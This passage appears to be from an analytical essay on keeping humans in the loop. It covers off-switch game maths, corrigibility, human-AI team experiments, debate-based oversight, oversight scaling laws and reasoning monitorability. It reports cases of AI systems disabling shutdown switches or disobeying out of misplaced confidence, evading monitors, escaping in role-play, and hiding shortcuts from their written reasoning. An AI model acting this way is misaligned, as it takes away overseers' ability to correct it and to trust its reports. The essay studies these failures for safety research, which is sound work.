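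People do make mistakes, of course. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong call with probability e in either case. Acting at once yields, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it:

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

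When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the robot should wait only if 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's chance of being wrong, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
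|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The human's judgment is equally good throughout this table. The robot stops deferring because it has become more confident, so deference that depends only on an AI's uncertainty fades as the AI learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Adults supervising a vastly superhuman AI might be in much the same position as the toddler.

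Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain on purpose, but an AI that doubts everything is not much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss gets steeper as the number of options grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more from those sources, and then decide for itself. An AI that could predict someone's preferences from years of their messages would have many such sources.

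Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried because he thinks a request to stop is itself evidence of danger. An AI that cares about human interests should become less confident when someone emphatically tells it to shut down. This is right, but how far its confidence should fall depends on how reliable the person is. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposals are good. A human who errs 10% of the time blocks 95 of the good ones and 45 of the 50 bad ones. So when she objects, the action is still good in 95 of 140 cases, or 68%, and the AI does better on average by going ahead.

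Thorstad's argument works much better for catastrophes, which are his main concern. If the harm from a bad action were 1,000 instead of 10, a 32% chance of one would be far more than enough to stop the AI. But this protection fades as the AI becomes more confident. Once it was 99.99% sure beforehand that the action was good, an objection would stop it only if it came from someone who erred less than about 1% of the time.

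If the AI's confidence is justified, overriding the human does not harm her, because in those cases she would, on average, have made things worse for herself. Performance is then no longer a reason to keep her in the loop. The danger is that p is the AI's own estimate and may be wrong.

### When the AI's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to a human who gives a series of orders while a robot infers her preferences from them. If she sometimes gives the wrong order, the best possible robot eventually does better for her than one that always obeys. It obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best by her own standards, and it would have done those things without being told.

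These results assume that the robot can represent whatever she cares about. Suppose its model of her covers price, taste and nutrition but leaves out religion. She orders halal lamb at twice the usual price, and the robot treats the order as a mistake because it has no other explanation. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little, and their owners could have been better off with blind obedience. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain her orders. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

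Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small programming error can break the guarantee. In his example, a sign error makes 10% of systems count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases the loss is real, so 5% of the time the system ignores an order to shut down and does 50 units of damage. It disobeys because, by its faulty calculation, the human is mistaken. Even if it gained the maximum of 2 units in every other case, the average result would be about −0.6.

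Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown order raises the best average result to 0.9, provided that the system cannot avoid the situation in which it could receive the order. If it can avoid that situation, it does, and the loss returns. Carey also finds a gap in the trial period. A system that cannot tell two actions apart may believe that it has predicted its owner's orders perfectly while planning to take the action she never chose. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module simple enough for engineers to verify, not on the correctness of everything the system believes.

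### Accepting correction whatever the AI believes

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty would not be enough. They imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The AI would learn from the programmers' protests that they were dissatisfied, but not that it had the wrong goal.

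"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such a system lets its creators alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any system it builds is correctable too. These requirements do not depend on how confident the AI is, so corrigibility need not fade as the capability gap grows.

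Specifying such a system is hard, even if the only correction is a shutdown button. A simple approach is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too large, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the AI indifferent between the two outcomes. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI maximises

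U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f if somebody does
where f = E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed]

Here U_N is the value of the AI's normal work, U_S rewards shutting down, and E is the expected value. For every action the AI might take beforehand, the correction f makes the expected value the same whether or not the button is pressed. The AI will then shut down when told to, and it won't give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

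This solution has strange side effects. Suppose the AI writes software for construction machinery. It would not spend even a second making the machines obey the shutdown button, because f compensates it for any failure to shut down properly.

The AI also gains by "managing the news". Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so simply watching the coin has an expected value of 5. If the AI builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of its work, given no press, rises to 10, and f gives the AI the same amount if the arm presses the button. The AI therefore builds the arm, although this does not make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues add that even "shut down" is hard to define for an AI halfway through constructing a building.

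Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements across a class of problems in which the AI can tamper with its own reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) trains an agent using its own prediction of what it would earn by refusing shutdown. The agent receives that amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus if it accepts. So far this method has been tested only in a small simulated grid, which is far simpler than the case of an AI that can build its own successors.

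Another proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to give AI no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. Thorstad objects that this would reduce performance too much. In a game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long one offers.

Developers might not need a perfect formula. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts as plausible AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. This stability would come from training, and experiments would have to show whether it lasts as the system becomes more capable.

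The off-switch numbers can also give a rough estimate of the value of corrigibility. With p at 0.95 and a human who errs 10% of the time, an AI that always defers scores 8.5 per decision instead of 9, so deferring loses half a point when the AI's judgment is sound. Now suppose some systems are faulty and propose only bad actions, but are as confident as the sound systems. Acting on each proposal would lose 10 points, while a human who lets one in ten through reduces the average loss to 1. Deference then raises the average score if more than one system in 19 is faulty. If each bad action by a faulty system lost 1,000 points, one in about 1,800 would be enough.

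Keeping a human in the loop can therefore still improve safety when the capability gap is already too large for her input to improve performance. But this calculation assumes that she still catches nine in ten bad proposals from a faulty system far more capable than she is. If such a system could persuade her to approve everything, her veto would not make it any safer.

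## Experiments with people and AI deciding together

Letting people veto an AI's answers improves results only if they fix more mistakes than they introduce, and experiments can count both. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person overrides it 12 times. Four of her overrides fix a mistake, and eight replace a right answer with a wrong one. The final score is 86, which is worse than the AI's score alone. Counting only the mistakes she fixed would make her overrides look helpful.

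Complementarity requires the pair to do better than the AI alone and better than the person alone. If the AI is the stronger of the two, the test is whether she fixes more answers than she spoils. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she fixes, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair's accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)c − as

so she improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than as. (If she makes the wrong call equally often in both kinds of case, this becomes the condition from the off-switch game, that she must be wrong less often than the AI.) As the AI improves, it leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Someone who fixes 40% of the errors of a 90% accurate AI can afford to spoil up to 4.4% of its right answers. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she can afford only 0.4%.

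To improve on an AI's decisions, a person has to be right in cases where the AI is wrong. For example, even a careful proofreader adds nothing if she misses the same typos as the software.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the pair with whichever did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations so that they could combine results from very different tasks. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.23 would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

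| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing between set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open-ended work) | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 on average, but the stronger partner, whether the person or the AI, would have done even better alone.

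Two tasks from a single research project illustrate the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate at both, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they spoiled four more of the AI's answers per hundred than they fixed. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, a net gain of 17 answers per hundred over the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, though they did not test it. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, people made the final decision. In the hotel task, a participant who contributed nothing and accepted every AI answer would have scored 73%, better than people typically did when working with the AI.

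The better result for creation tasks may come from dividing the work, since a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. But the estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so this doesn't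 show that the shortfall is growing, but it has not disappeared with more capable AI.

Only 171 of the newer results included a test of the AI alone. The great majority of experiments can therefore show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The performance reason for keeping people in the loop depends on that second comparison.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways too. Effects varied widely between experiments, so the average loss of 0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or insurer.

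### Evidence from medicine

The largest medical trial tested a way of dividing breast screening between AI and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI assessed each scan first. It sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped the radiologists look for tumours, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

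Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

This is strong evidence that AI can improve a screening programme while people keep the final decision. It doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different system, from Google, on its own on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms.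 These rates are not comparable with the Swedish ones because the follow-up was longer. British screening normally uses more than one reader, so the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform the whole service. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm because the new scans differed from the earlier ones. Even if radiologists stopped reading scans, someone or something would have to notice such changes.

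Microsoft's October 2026 study instead compared its system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. MAI-DxO runs several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each further test against its cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test cases, in which the doctor or AI has to ask questions and order tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and generalist physicians with reference materials 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

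The comparison is a little unfair to doctors. In *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports the news site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give cases this hard to specialists or to a team. More importantly for the performance reason, these figures compare AI with people and don't test the two working together. MAI-DxO still got 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. A physician working with it might have caught some of those errors, or might have changed more right answers than wrong ones, and we can't tell which from the two separate scores. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

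A smaller trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) included the missing comparison. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either the usual reference tools or those tools plus the language model GPT-4. Experts then graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial had only six cases and used a model that is now very old, so the scores are of little use today. But it does show that experts may not improve much when given an AI that outperforms them.

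### Trusting AI too much or too little

Physicians who dismiss good suggestions rely on AI too little, and they replace a larger share of its correct answers with wrong ones. The opposite fault is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, which leads people to correct a smaller share of its errors.

In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's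 health was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many cancers radiologists miss in practice. But it is a reason not to assume that expertise protects people from bad advice.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British screening readers looked for cancers that an AI had missed. They found a median of 71% unaided, but only 39% when they used the AI. The readers had the skill to correct the AI, but they used that skill less when working with it.

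The same people can have both faults. In another study, radiologists used CheXpert, an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them, but on average they did no better with it than without it. Autor and Manyika (2025) write in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that the radiologists often overrode the tool's confident predictions and often accepted its uncertain ones in place of their own better judgment. They needed to know when to trust the tool, because telling them to trust it more, or less, would have fixed only half the problem.

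Explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to the pairs' performance in the 2024 pooled analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because participants had so little chance to learn. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study lasted one session of about 30 questions and never told participants whether they had been right. When participants received both explanations and the correct answers, pairs outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.30, but with explanations alone they fell short by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

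Feedback may also improve the human-AI pair's score by teaching people to intervene less, which does little to support the performance reason for keeping them in the loop. In the three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were and they had useful signals to learn from. Good feedback is also slow or missing in many jobs; a radiologist who wrongly clears a scan, for example, may not find out for two years.

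Making the advice easier to check could also help. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can inspect a marked spot with little effort, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped in the Swedish trial but not in the GPT-4 trial, though neither trial tested that explanation. The evidence on training is less encouraging. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI still reasoned worse when researchers planted errors in its advice. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course.

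### Supporting experts or replacing them

The economist David Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, blame many of these failures on the wrong kind of tool. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which work without supervision, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only to people with the expertise to use them. They argue that a machine built to replace an expert usually makes a poor assistant if it falls short. CheXpert was designed to read scans as a radiologist would, but it lacked the patient histories that radiologists use. Radiologists also could not discuss a disagreement with it, so they could only choose between its answer and their own.

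Autor and Manyika's most vivid case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The startled pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced at least 19 warning and caution messages. They stalled a plane that could still fly, and it crashed. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while she flies. It keeps her in practice, and if it fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. They report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself.

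When automation is good but imperfect, keeping people on standby as a backup weakens the attention and skill they need to step in, so a less automated tool can give better results overall. This is a persuasive argument for human participation, but only while the automation is imperfect. Autor and Manyika accept this condition, and say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission. In August 2025 they expected that AI would not be ready to take over expert jobs for most of the next decade, a forecast that is now much more contested.

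They also cite a study of 2,133 medical cases (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) in which doctors and AI together were right about 15 to 20% more often than AI alone. They describe the doctors as reviewing the AI's suggestions, but the study used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, so no doctor had the chance to override anything. The result is still good evidence that doctors knew things the models did not, and Berger and colleagues call such gains from statistical combination well documented. A formula can weight each opinion by its track record, which people find hard to do, but it also makes the doctor one source of data among several instead of the person who decides.

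Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, draws nearly the opposite lesson from many of the same experiments. In *When Humans Add Negative Value* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that human involvement already lowers quality in many analytical tasks, and that keeping a human in the loop "must die or be drastically reduced." He makes exceptions for creative work and for people who are still better than the AI. He also argues that if an AI is 95% accurate immediately and almost for free, few companies will pay for half an hour of expert labour to reach 96%.

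Nielsen's best evidence shows what happens as the capability gap widens. In 2025, OpenAI found that doctors could improve an older model's answers to health questions, but not those of a model released some months later. In a separate study of treatment decisions, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, but no better. Nielsen misstates a result from the GPT-4 trial, writing that the model solved over 92% of the cases, when 92% was its median grade for reasoning.

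The pooled experiments support Nielsen on tasks where AI is clearly better and a person can override any answer, but they don't support removing people from every process that contains such a task. The Swedish trial got better results by changing which scans radiologists spent their time on. Nielsen recommends something similar for business forecasts, with the AI making the forecast and referring only the uncertain items to an analyst. This helps if the AI can identify the items it is likely to get wrong and the analyst has relevant information the AI lacks.

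Nielsen also distinguishes judgment (how to do a task and whether the result is good) from agency (the decision to start it). He expects judgment to lose its value as AI improves but thinks agency remains essential for now. This leaves people with roughly the role that Thinking Machines gives them, which is to decide what machines should think about. The experiments described here didn't test that role, because the researchers chose the tasks.

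### Skills and goals that change

A session of 30 questions is too short for people to lose a skill. The only direct evidence Sánchez found on this comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where 19 experienced doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without AI. The doctors may have grown dependent on the AI's prompts, but the study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. If the effect is real, a team that beats AI alone in its first month might not do so in its third year. Learning when to trust the AI would improve the team's results over time, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

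The experiments also need a right answer that stays the same while people work, so they cannot test choices such as naming a child, where people may form their preferences only while deciding. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. Thinking Machines accepts that people matter least where the goal is fixed, so losses on fixed questions count less against its thesis than Nielsen's argument suggests. But the company still needs evidence that people improve the results when goals change.

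Extrapolating to vastly superhuman AI is harder still. In the hotel experiment, the AI outscored people by 18 percentage points. If an AI were 99.9% accurate, a person who fixed 40% of its errors would still lower the score if they also spoiled more than about four right answers in 10,000, and few people are that careful. The calculation also works only if someone can score the answers. On questions too hard for any person, researchers might not know whether an override had fixed a mistake or made one, and an AI that was trying to mislead its overseer would make it even harder to tell.

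## Experiments with weaker overseers and stronger models

People can often check work they could not have done. Someone who has failed for an hour to finish a sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated numbers. If most of what AI does were like this, people could catch its mistaken or harmful actions even if it were far more capable than they are, and the safety reason for keeping them in the loop would still hold.

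Mathematical proof is the best case. An AI can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. The check is as reliable for a proof that no human could have found as for one in a school textbook. A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof, because the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

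A long-term business plan is much harder to check. Suppose an AI advises a furniture maker to close its shops and spend ten years building a rental business. The directors can check the arithmetic and the sources, but whether the plan is good depends on what customers and rivals do over the next decade. To judge that in advance, the directors would need to forecast about as well as the AI does. Waiting ten years won't fully settle it either, because nobody will know how the company would have done if it had kept its shops open.

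Software is in between, because tests show whether a program works on the inputs someone thought to try, but not on others.

### Debate and critique

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system. Many of them use AI to turn a hard check into an easier one. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, this works as follows:

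1. Someone poses a question with two possible answers, such as whether the furniture maker should close its shops.
2. Two equally capable AI systems each defend one answer.
3. Over several rounds, each reads the other's arguments and attacks their weak points.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right.
5. If the debate is part of training, the developer rewards the winner, so that the systems learn to argue in ways that convince the judge.

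The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent. If one debater claims that customers keep a rented sofa for four years, and the other points out that the cited survey found four months, the judge can settle the point by reading the survey, without understanding the rental market. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) aims for the same simplification by having the AI systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to points the judge can verify.

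In AI-assisted critique, a model lists the flaws in a model's answer for a person to check. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) combines critique with debate. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and her verdict is used as the reward. All these methods assume that a person can recognise a flaw once someone points it out. That is plausible for a misquoted survey, but less so for a subtle error in a ten-year forecast.

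The person may also carry out a check badly, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If both rates are at most 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 20% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 1% of the time. But the rounds may not be independent, because a person who misunderstands how rental contracts work could make the same mistake in all three.

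### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on people as judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few outsiders know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

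The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably be wrong about how American policy affected the market for them. This let the researchers measure how often debate corrected judges and how often it misled them.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers, which could be wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison matters because most people who use AI at work get advice from a single system.

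The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. A judge who merely stopped trusting a false belief and guessed at random would improve from 41.3% to about 50%, and the judges finished less than eight points above that. The group with the single adviser also started ten points higher, so it had fewer errors to correct. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

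Other results suggest ways to improve human oversight. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more reliable, so an overseer could ask for more evidence when she felt unsure.

Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models knew far more about the topics than the people did, so they had less to gain from debate. Still, the results give developers who hope to automate the judge reason for caution.

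Carro and colleagues' review of earlier research shows that the benefit of debate depends heavily on what the debaters know. Debate clearly helped when they could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such a text it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the evidence in favor of debate therefore concerns gaps in information, which a debater can close by quoting the right sentence. A vastly superhuman AI would also reason better than its judge, who might be unable to understand some of its reasons however long the debate was.

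### How the odds change as the gap grows

To study the size of the gap directly, researchers need many pairs of overseers and overseen systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used AI models on both sides. In each of four games, one model tried to get past oversight and another tried to stop it. They measured skill in Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

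1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the other side's rating minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 400 points gives 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a gap of 800 gives about 1%.

This formula applies to skill at a particular game, not general ability. For example, a much cleverer opponent has no advantage at noughts and crosses once both players know how to force a draw. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model a separate general rating, from the public ranking Chatbot Arena, and measured how skill on each side of each game rose with that rating. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

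| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly eliminating the rest | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour that a model has added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company in a role-played story | 9.4% |

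Oversight seems to succeed most often in debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so oversight was close to useless there at this gap. It usually failed in the other three games, where guessing almost never works.

The trends within the games are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges picked the right side more often, while more capable debaters won barely more often. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because more capable models were more likely to produce a working program. Among working programs, their backdoors were no harder to detect.

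The estimates in the table already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the task favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally able. A single step leaves the overseer 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each has a 50% chance of success, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise the overall success rate to 33%, but eight lower it to 27% because there are more chances to fail.

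If the task favours neither side, extra steps lower the success rate, from 1% with one step to 0.8% with two. Nesting therefore helps only when the overseer starts with an advantage, such as when checking the work is easier than doing it. It would improve safety more for AI that writes proofs than for AI that writes business plans.

Developers may also have to succeed with every new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues consider the case in which any failure means losing control permanently. If each generation carried a 10% risk of this, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven generations.

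None of these percentages is an estimate for a real system. Engels and colleagues told models to play the adversary, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. They also assume that trends in skill stay linear, that the steps of nested oversight are independent, and that debaters compete instead of cooperating against the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability. The hidden behaviour in Backdoor Code was often obvious to humans, which suggests that real cases could be harder to detect. Nested oversight also requires the overseer to make the next model trustworthy, not just catch it misbehaving once.

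No people took part in these experiments, and a person's rating relative to a future AI is unknown. The finding most likely to carry over to people is that oversight usually gets harder as the gap between overseer and AI grows, and that how quickly it does so depends heavily on the task.

### Watching how a model works

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI's answer is good may still be able to tell whether the AI did something forbidden to produce it. A bank's compliance officer, for example, can notice that a trader has exceeded his limit without being a better trader. This kind of oversight depends on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, warns that some of the most useful monitoring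 techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

One of these techniques is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. It works only while the reasoning reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally made a model's reasoning less accurate, because a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model had improved far more than it had. Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

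Even if developers avoid that mistake, greater capability may have a similar effect. A skilled adult does more of a long division in her head than a child does, so her written work reveals less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two comparisons don't establish a general rule, but both suggest that reasoning becomes less visible as models become more capable. OpenAI is concerned enough to have proposed tying limits on AI capability to monitorability.

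The alternative is to look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further model to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the rebuilt activity is accurate, the description must have contained the information needed to rebuild it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable explanations, so people still need other methods to confirm the descriptions.

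Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly for a full account of their mechanisms. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey says the team now concentrates on safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can currently help investigators explain a model's behaviour and catch some problems that its written reasoning leaves out, but they can't certify that a model is safe.

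### When AI checks AI

People cannot read the reasoning of every AI agent, since a large company's agents may produce more text in an hour than a person could read in a year. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which detectors called probes examine a model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, AI investigators follow up, and people respond last. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

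When a person relies on a second AI to check the first, her approval is only as reliable as the second AI's report. An editor who reads both languages can check a machine translation against the original herself, but if she reads only one, she has to ask another program whether the translation is accurate. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and the person who reviews its reports correctly stops 90% of those. Together they stop 85.5%. Even if she made no mistakes, they could stop at most 95%, because she never sees the actions the monitor misses.

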